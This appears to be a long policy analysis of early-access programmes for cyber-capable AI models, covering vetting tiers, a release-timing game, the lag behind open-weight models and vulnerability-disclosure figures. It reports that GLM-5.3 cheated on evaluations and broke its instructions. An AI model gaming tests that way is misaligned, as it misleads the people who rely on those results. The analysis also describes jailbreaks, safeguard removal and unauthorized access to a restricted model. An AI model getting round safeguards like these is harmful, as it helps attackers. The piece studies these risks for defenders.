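OpenAI has a separate track for government users, with stricter limits on use. The contract, the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, allows only defensive work for an approved government mission, for government systems or for infrastructure that a government has designated for protection. It forbids offensive operations and unauthorised access. Contractors may use their access for that work but not for their own corporate security. The contract does not require agencies to report the flaws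 they find, so it does not settle whether they may keep a flaw secret.

NATO's communications agency has used OpenAI's models for up to 300 billion tokens of input and output in a month. France, Germany and Poland have received access through their national cyber agencies, according to OpenAI, and a Ukrainian ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Some of these recipients may have used models that the public could also buy.

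The preview of the GPT-5.6 models was a clearer case of early access. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI first offered the models only to a limited number of organisations that the US government had approved. The offer included versions with relaxed safeguards, which refused fewer requests. The government helped decide who got access, whereas OpenAI's own programme was supposed to rely on objective checks.

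### The application

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of permissive access with three tiers. Its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered public Opus and Sonnet models, now also covers Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access. These are the main conditions, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
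|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

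An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the security work. Organisations give their registration details. Applicants must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. If their software uses a key to access the model, they must replace the key at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys in this tier.

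For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for background checks on users, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. It also asks for evidence that the team does red-team work. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a published vulnerability. A smaller firm must be at least a year old and provide several other proofs, including proof that it has two certified testers and a recent test report or client reference. This route takes more paperwork, but it lets lesser-known companies qualify.

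Specialized Access is for teams that attack critical infrastructure with permission, for example to test flight software or transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government, and applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not automatically qualify an applicant. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure.

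Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. A security firm with permission to protect its own systems needs separate approval to work for clients, and its staff must review the results before the client gets them. Many small organisations hire outsiders for their security, so this approval may matter more to them than a tier of their own.

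The two-week review target for Red Team Access is longer than the entire lead defenders get in Landolt and colleagues' model. In the autumn, high demand was slowing reviews further. Teams that qualify before a new AI model arrives avoid most of this delay, since the tiers are meant to cover later models too.

OpenAI similarly requires applicants to describe their work, pass a check of their government ID and accept legal terms. Since 1 September, individual Daybreak users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. An organisation may give access only to its own staff and must not resell it. If misuse of its account harms a third party, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, without the usual limit on its liability. That could deter a small firm, which could lose more than the access is worth.

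### Monitoring and stored data

Identity checks cannot stop an approved user from turning malicious or losing control of an account, so both companies also monitor how people use the models. To investigate a suspicious request, they need a record of it. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in its programme to let it retain their data, unless they already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit permissive models for customers who do not want it to keep any data.

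Records of how security teams use these models are sensitive because the teams' requests may describe unpatched flaws in their own networks. An attacker who obtained the records could use them to break in. Anthropic is preparing a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI customers can refuse to let the company train on their Daybreak data, but it may still store that data.

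The cloud service a customer buys access through can make monitoring harder. Amazon's service, Bedrock, does not yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic normally requires, so Anthropic limits access there to organisations with a data-retention exemption. OpenAI has offered both Daybreak tiers on Bedrock since August, according to its announcement *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). A hospital that already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud could therefore find OpenAI's programme much easier to join than Anthropic's.

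### Prices and credits

Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost just under $20,000, so the full amount would pay for about 5,000 such searches. Once the preview ends, participants pay $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it generates. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose maintainers have to deal with the findings. In August it added $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

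OpenAI made a larger commitment on 3 September. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships to protect essential services around the world. This total is hard to compare with Anthropic's credits because it includes staff help as well as use of the models. If the companies value credits at list price, the credits cost them less than the announced sums.

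Subsidies can bring in paying customers later. OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). A water company with a small budget may need free credits to use a model at all, but it will need other funding if the subsidy ends before its security work is finished.

### Which offerings are early access?

The table below sorts the main offerings by what recipients got that the public did not. "Early access" here means access to a more capable model than the public could use at the time.

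| Date in 2026 | Model | Recipients | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, about 200 from June | Early access |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted vendors, organisations and researchers | Permissive version |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Permissive version |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 preview | Organisations approved by the US government | Early access, for some with fewer refusals |
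| By August | Mythos 5 | Glasswing members | Permissive version of Fable 5 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | Permissive version |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | Permissive version with extra training |
| September | GPT-6 Astra's advanced security functions | A small group of testers | Permissive version |
| October | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 | Cyber Verification Program | Permissive versions; Mythos 5.1 depends on the public Fable model |
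| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Early access, in security tasks |

Mythos 5 stopped being early access when Anthropic released Fable 5, although nothing changed for its users. Anthropic says Fable 5 made Mythos 5 broadly available, with dual-use security work blocked. Glasswing members then had a less restricted model than the public, but no longer a more capable one. Later Mythos models count as early access only while they are more capable than the newest public Fable model.

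GPT-6 Cyber is the hardest model to classify. It comes from the same family as a public model, but the public cannot use it, and OpenAI's results suggest that it is better at security work. It narrows the hidden frontier gap for defenders who have access to it, but only in security, not in areas such as AI research or biology.

A permissive version can still give defenders a head start, as long as the safeguards on the public model hold. Fable 5 gave the public access to the underlying model, but attackers had to bypass its safeguards to use it as Glasswing members used Mythos 5. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring may catch some of the rest, but an attacker can keep trying new prompts. Attackers can't do this with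 an unreleased model because they have no access to it.

Attackers can also avoid safeguards by using an open-weight model modified to remove its refusals. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against such attackers. The open model may be weaker than the one in Blue, but attackers can use it for tasks that Blue refuses to do for defenders.

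## How long a head start defenders need and how long it lasts

Early access gives defenders a head start only while attackers have nothing as good. Landolt and colleagues used a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker to estimate how long that period should last for Mythos Preview, and arrived at 168 days, or about five and a half months. Some real head starts can also be measured from events since April 2026, and several were much shorter than that.

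### The release game

The laboratory, which has finished a new model, moves first. It chooses a window W, the number of week-long rounds in which the defender has the model and the attacker does not. If W is 0, both sides get the model immediately. If W is 12, the defender gets it immediately and the attacker uses the previous generation for 12 weeks, until the new model becomes public. The laboratory can also impose an embargo, so that both sides keep the old model for all 48 rounds of the game.

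The defender and the attacker then race over one, two or three flaws, with the defender trying to ship a patch and the attacker trying to build a working exploit. In each weekly round, each side takes one action on one flaw, and can try again the next week if it fails. Any action can fail except shipping a finished patch.

Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also derive an exploit from it and skip the search for the flaw.

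An attacker with a finished exploit can use it every week. Each attack does one unit of damage if nobody has patched the flaw. After the patch ships, another 11% of users install it each week, and the damage per attack falls in proportion until everyone has the patch, about nine weeks later.

Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and they solve the game backwards. The best moves in the last round determine what each position is worth in the round before, and so on back to the start. This gives the defender's expected loss for every W, provided that both sides play as well as they can. The laboratory then compares its payoffs:

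payoff = defender welfare − 0.05 × weeks for which the laboratory withholds the model from the attacker

Defender welfare is the negative of expected damage, minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The laboratory weighs this against a delay cost, which represents what it loses by not selling the model to everyone. The delay cost is zero for an immediate release and largest for an embargo. Roughly, the laboratory extends the window until another week of exclusive access would prevent less than a twentieth of a unit of damage.

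### The rates

Landolt and colleagues base their nine weeks for installation on repair records from the security company Edgescan, which reports that software companies take 63 days on average to fix a flaw. They may have made installation too fast. If users install a patch at a steady pace over nine weeks, the average user has it after four and a half weeks, half the average in Edgescan's records.

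No public data show how likely a model is to write a working exploit in a given week. The language-model personas therefore estimated the weekly chances of success, using GPT-5.1, which was not among the models they rated. These are their average estimates for the two generations in the Mythos case:

| Action | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
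| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The chance of building an exploit nearly doubles between the two models, while the chance of writing a patch rises by less than a third. By these estimates, Mythos Preview helps attackers more than defenders if both have it.

### One flaw, worked through

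These rates give the average times for a single flaw. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 weeks, including one round to ship the patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks. The last users install the patch around week 19.

Suppose each side takes exactly its average time. After a general release, the attacker can exploit unpatched systems for about three weeks before the patch ships, and then a shrinking number of systems for nine more weeks. The damage totals 7.6 units. If the defender has exclusive access, the attacker starts a week and a half after the patch ships, and the damage is 3.1 units. Exclusive access prevents more than half the damage, mainly because it removes the attacker's three-week lead.

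Luck matters a great deal, because a step that takes four weeks on average can take one week or ten. With the rates above, the defender ships a patch before the attacker has an exploit about 25% of the time after a general release. With exclusive access for the defender, where the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 throughout, that rises to about 49%.

If the attacker gets Mythos Preview two weeks after the defender, the defender wins 28% of the races, hardly more than with no window. With a nine-week window, the defender wins 45%, close to the maximum. Nine weeks thus provide most of the benefit for a single flaw that the defender starts looking for on the first day.

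This simplified calculation uses the paper's rates but leaves out exploits that attackers derive from patches, which can save them a lot of work. An attacker with Opus 4.6 who has not found the flaw when the patch ships needs 5.9 weeks on average with the patch, compared with 11.7 weeks without it.

### What the full game adds

The full game includes patch-derived exploits and the choice between several flaws. Landolt and colleagues first gave both sides the same model and upgraded them together through five generations, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Better models don't speed up users who take nine weeks to install a patch, and attackers who finish an exploit earlier have longer to use it against them.

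When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose from −13.22 to −9.47, a 28% smaller loss, and the frequency of attacks fell by about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of rates for each new model to allow for errors in the rates, and based the spread on how much the personas disagreed. Giving defenders early access was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the model, with the highest share for Mythos Preview. The median window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks with a single flaw. The best window with two flaws was 24 weeks, which is where the 168 days comes from.

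The best window doubles from 12 weeks for one flaw to 24 weeks (168 days) for two because the defender can work on only one flaw at a time. Shipping one patch takes 10.2 weeks of work on average, and shipping two takes 20.3, so both windows are slightly longer than the work requires.

Defenders who work faster need a shorter early-access window. For a single flaw, the median window was 25 weeks when OpenAI's o4-mini replaced GPT-4o, about twice as long as for Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues also varied each rate separately and found that the speed of writing and testing patches affected the damage most. A defender who cannot get a longer window may therefore gain more from faster testing than from a model that finds more flaws.

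### How much weight the 168 days can bear

The game includes at most three flaws because the number of possible positions grows exponentially with each one, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands. A maintainer with a long backlog would need a longer window than the game implies, while a large company with many engineers working on different flaws at once would need a shorter one. The game can't be used to weigh these cases against each other because a single defender represents everyone from the browser maker to the hospital that installs its updates.

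The best window also depends on the assumed cost of delay, and a higher cost shortens it. Landolt and colleagues could not find real figures for this cost, so they tried a range of values and settled on one for which the best window was neither zero nor the whole game. The case for a window of middle length therefore comes partly from their choice of cost. A real laboratory counts its own lost sales, and they acknowledge that it may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

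The random draws cover less uncertainty than the 80% to 95% might suggest. They reflect disagreement between five personas that all use the same model and read the same evidence, so an error they share would be in every draw. The game also gives each generation fixed rates, although UK AISI found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better at hacking than the first.

The rate at which an attacker with Mythos Preview turns patches into exploits looks too low. At 0.29 per week, the attacker needs about three and a half weeks per patch, but Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that this time has fallen from days or weeks to hours. They report that the rate has little effect on their results, though its effect in the worked example seems moderate. If the attacker has an exploit as soon as the patch ships, the damage under exclusive access rises from 3.1 units to 4.5, still well below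 the 7.6 units after a general release.

The game's other simplifications bias its results in different directions. Unlike any real defender, the defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got and can use that to decide which flaw to patch first. The attacker has no costs and attacks whenever an attack does damage, so the game probably overstates the harm. Landolt and colleagues argue that a gap in capability still protects the defender without these two assumptions. They are more cautious about the length of the window, because nobody has checked the conversion from rounds to calendar weeks against a real release.

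The game's biggest omission for a laboratory making a real decision is competition. The attacker gets the new model only when the laboratory chooses, because the game has no rival company, thief or open-weight model that could provide similar capabilities sooner. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories, repeated releases and safeguards to future work, and all three affected the first real early-access window.

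### Sixteen days until a comparable public model

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The table shows how long it took for other models to approach Mythos Preview, or for the public to get a model of its class.

| Event | Days after 7 April | What attackers could get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 | Similar skill, with safeguards |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, 9 June | 63 | A model of the same class, with dual-use security work blocked |
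| Moonshot AI's planned date for Kimi K3's weights, 27 July | 111 | A weaker model whose safeguards did not stop attacks in tests |
| Anthropic publishes tests of GLM-5.3, 29 September | 175 | An open-weight model with nearly the same success at building exploits |

The first three intervals are shorter than 168 days. The fourth is slightly longer, but it runs to the date of the tests, and GLM-5.3 was available before then.

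On 30 April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* that UK AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, but that GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. Anthropic, which controlled access to Mythos Preview, had no control over when OpenAI would release a model.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI says models catch up this quickly because their hacking skill increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. Every lab wants those improvements for commercial reasons, so rivals can reach a dangerous level of hacking skill without aiming for it.

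Still, attackers did not gain the full abilities of Mythos Preview after 16 days. In OpenAI's example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the React flaw. If its safeguards had been useless, GPT-5.5 would have cut the head start to little more than the two-week window in the worked example, which barely helps the defender. With perfect safeguards, it would not have shortened the head start at all. The actual effect was somewhere in between and varied by attacker, because a skilled group with time to try many prompts gets past more refusals than a beginner.

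The same applies to Fable 5 after 63 days. According to mythos.one, a website that summarises Anthropic's public statements, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. As long as this works, an attacker who asks for an exploit gets only the older model's help, much as during the window in the game. Anthropic can then sell the new model to everyone and still keep attackers behind in this area.

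The length of the head start also depended on when a defender got access. The first partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than the table shows. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had one week before the release of Fable 5 and at most 119 days before an open-weight model came close. A company that never joined got GPT-5.5 on the same day as attackers, so it had no head start.

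### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models set a firmer limit on the head start, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the delay before these models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. It compares two of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's servers.

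The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the gap at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

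UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 215 days, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. The 168-day window falls inside the newer range, so a head start based on the lag could be more than a month too short or too long.

But this lag, unlike the window in the game, runs from the public release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight model with similar skill. During that time, attackers could also use the closed model if they got past its safeguards. Defenders with early access have the closed model before its release, which lengthens their head start. However, the lag is an average over many tasks, and an attacker may need only one kind of skill.

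A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker can make about 70 with the DeepSeek model. The extra attempts partly make up for its lower skill, but they help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

UK AISI warned that these results were not a forecast of how quickly open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Tests of the next two models provide some evidence. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights in July. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models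 did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, took over the simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts in July. No model had done this before Mythos Preview in April. By July, the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. This difference matters to an attacker who has a single chance before someone notices, but may matter little to one who can repeat the attack until it works.

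Two months later, GLM-5.3 closed most of the remaining gap with Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests that Anthropic published on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 harder tasks in open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Vonk also reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

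Anthropic had a stake in this result, since it sells a closed model and has warned about open-weight models that lack safeguards. Independent evidence supports the result but is less striking. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before September is February or March, shortly before the announcement of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at building exploits while being somewhat weaker overall.

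Some tests of open-weight models also need checking, because an answer that a model gets by cheating is weak evidence of its skill against a real target. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Irregular's earlier *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concluded that the best closed models were still clearly ahead on the hardest tasks. The company attributed their lead less to knowledge of security than to their ability to keep a long attack on course after setbacks.

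For simpler work, the lag may already be zero. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November experiment by the Israeli firm A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of its test websites. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of the five closed models tested, and GLM-5.3 found 86%. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI and included GPT-5.6 Sol, but not a Mythos model or GPT-6 Astra. Finding flaws in small websites is also much easier than finding them in a browser that thousands of engineers have examined. But many organisations run similar websites, and a head start that depends on Chrome being hard to attack doesn't help them protect those sites.

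### Forecasts and what happened

In June 2026, people involved in early access forecast how long defenders' head start would last. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. In the same week, Andrew Strait of UK AISI estimated that open models might be only five to seven months behind the frontier, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

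Strait's estimate fits the evidence better so far. Five months after 7 April is early September, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own tests by the end of that month. Anthropic's forecast could still be right, because it was about many companies, but attackers need a model from only one. A defender who had planned for the earliest date in that forecast would have been at least two months late.

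Defenders need to know when an attacker could first get the capability, and averages are a poor guide to that date. The estimates for open-weight models describe typical performance on a set of tests, but the first damaging attack may come from a model that is unusually good at one thing.

### Leaks, imitation and patches

A head start can also end when outsiders gain access to the restricted model, even if no rival has caught up. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a small group in a private Discord channel got access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They guessed the model's web address and got in through an outside contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group based its guess on information hackers had taken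 from Mercor, which supplies AI training data.

Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for attacks but still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had found no sign that the intrusion affected its core systems. Anthropic did not confirm what the group did, but the reported details make this the best-documented case of outsiders using a restricted model.

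Defenders had no head start over this group. If its members had been criminals, they would have had Mythos Preview at the same time as most of its official users. They used it on servers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could cut them off once it knew about them, but someone who stole the model's weights could keep using it indefinitely. Each new member or contractor with access adds another way in, so admitting more defenders to a programme increases the risk that their head start will end early.

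Rivals may also shorten the lag through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser to President Trump, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. The accusation is unproven, though The Decoder sees some support for it in Kimi K3's test results. If distillation does explain part of the catching up, restricted access has a second benefit, because rivals without access can't start collecting a model's answers until its general release.

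The defenders' own patches also reveal flaws to attackers, even those who have only public models, and a longer window does not prevent this. Landolt and colleagues find that, in the worst case, attackers derive 21% of their exploits from patches when there is one flaw and 54% when there are two. With two flaws, an attacker can study the patch for one while the defender is still working on the other.

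In the game, this route disappears once about 45% of all users install a given patch each week, so that everyone has it in a little over two weeks. The calibrated rate is 11%. Software that updates itself, such as a browser, can come much closer to the faster rate than equipment that a technician must take out of service. A laboratory can therefore close this gap only by helping users install patches faster, which takes more than a powerful model.

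### After the window

By December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI had spent five months building the test, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. An open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview is therefore no longer close to the best closed models.

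Each such advance can give defenders who get the stronger model early a new head start, but it does not extend the old one. GLM-5.3 may find a flaw in October that Mythos Preview could find in April, whether or not OpenAI has a better model by then. Defenders with the newest model have to repair the flaws it reveals while still working through the backlog from the previous one.

How much harm follows when a head start ends is uncertain. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of harm. A wave of reports of critical vulnerabilities followed, including flaws in PHP and GitLab, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models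 & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" had been the right word.

The sharp rise in published vulnerabilities could mean that defenders are using the new models well, since a published vulnerability is one that somebody reported, often together with a patch. An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Lambert cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. But a month or two is a short time to look for harm, since a careful intruder tries not to be noticed.

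## From finding flaws to repairing systems

A head start protects people only if defenders use it to patch vulnerable machines. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress in software security was now limited by the speed of checking, reporting and patching vulnerabilities, rather than finding them. A flaw the company later reported in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers, is an example.

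When a server accepted a connection with a rarely used option, the kernel could free a piece of memory while another processor core was still reading it. An attacker who got data into that memory quickly enough could influence what the kernel did next, without logging in. Claude wrote an exploit that took full control of some servers. The kernel's developers released a patch in mid-October that changed only four lines. But the kernel versions that Ubuntu and Red Hat supply were still vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accept the type of connection the exploit uses, and saw scanning that looked like a search for this flaw.

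Administrators could protect their servers in the meantime by turning off a network feature or blocking the unusual traffic. Those who relied on the ordinary Ubuntu or Red Hat update stayed exposed for about two weeks after the patch revealed the flaw's location to attackers.

### What each step needs

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines *candidates* as all the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produces, before anyone checks them. The first check is to reproduce the problem. A model can do much of this itself if it can run the program as well as read the code. PPC Land reports that Mozilla's early audits with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. That changed with a *harness*, software around the model that lets it run code and discard suspected flaws it can't reproduce.

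OpenAI automated this step in October, when it searched the Linux kernel for flaws with an unreleased model. The system found 2,300 candidate flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the computer. Hackaday puts the cost at about $1.2 million. Exploits also save work for whoever receives the report. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said that a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it right away.

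In Anthropic's open-source programme, people recheck only some of the findings, and Anthropic sends many others to maintainers without this step. For each recheck, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, judges its severity and, if the flaw is real, writes a report for the maintainer. Judging severity is harder to automate than reproducing a flaw because severity depends on how people use the software. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings and found that they matched exactly in 88% of cases. The firms agreed less often when Claude rated a finding critical, giving the same rating to 170 of 302 such findings.

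Maintainers disagreed with Claude more often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A rating that is too high wastes maintainers' time even if the flaw is real, because they deal with the most serious reports first.

The next step is to write a patch, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this too. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, found that some of the patches Anthropic's scanner suggested were almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. One report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

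A patch also has to leave the rest of the program working. Google's CodeMender writes patches for open-source projects and checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and doesn't break existing functions. Google's engineers still review every patch before sending it, according to tl;dr sec.

Maintainers often collect several patches for one release, which saves work but delays the earliest ones. Some now release sooner. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, decided to release more often after different researchers independently found flaws that AI tools had already identified. Curl moved its October release a few weeks earlier because of one significant flaw, and the same release fixed 21 less serious ones (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

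Installing the patch is the step that depends least on the model that found the flaw. A Red Hat executive estimates that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). In the release-timing game by Landolt and colleagues, the average user has a patch sooner, after about a month. Attackers can use the delay. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites tests in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

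### Anthropic's open-source figures

By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The company's figures for serious flaws form this sequence:

- The model found 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- People assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.
- Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them.

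The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic sent without a human check, using the model's own rating, so not all of them are among the 1,752 that people assessed.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 (6%) of them, including 14% of the serious ones. Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", meaning reported to maintainers rather than made public (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The 97 patched flaws are 0.4% of the 23,019 candidates, but that percentage is a poor measure of how quickly maintainers work, because nobody had told them about most of the candidates.

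The November figures in the next table include findings from other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

| Flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without a human check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled to 12%. Over the same period, the number of candidates Anthropic had not reported grew from about 21,400 to 32,900. Many of these will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, but some are real flaws. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of them. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it has not reported many of the rest because it lacks the capacity.

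In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) calculated in June that working through all the candidates would take about 2.4 years at the rate of the first two months. Other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. The security company Aisle found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. By September, Garrity had counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report reached them. In these cases the delay caused only duplicate work, but an attacker could just as easily find a flaw that is waiting to be reported.

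### The dispute over the data

In June, Bruce Schneier criticised the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

Anthropic had given several reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers get before publication, and publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Some maintainers also patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and probably misses some. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding work for maintainers who already had too much to do.

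The argument about the 90 days is now weaker, because that period ended by 20 August for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May. On 2 November the company knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all of them were for flaws in the May reports, more than 900 of those 1,596 reports would still have no known patch. Anthropic had sent most of the May reports without a human check, so they may include false alarms, duplicates and bugs with no effect on security. The figures therefore don't prove that maintainers neglected 900 dangerous flaws.

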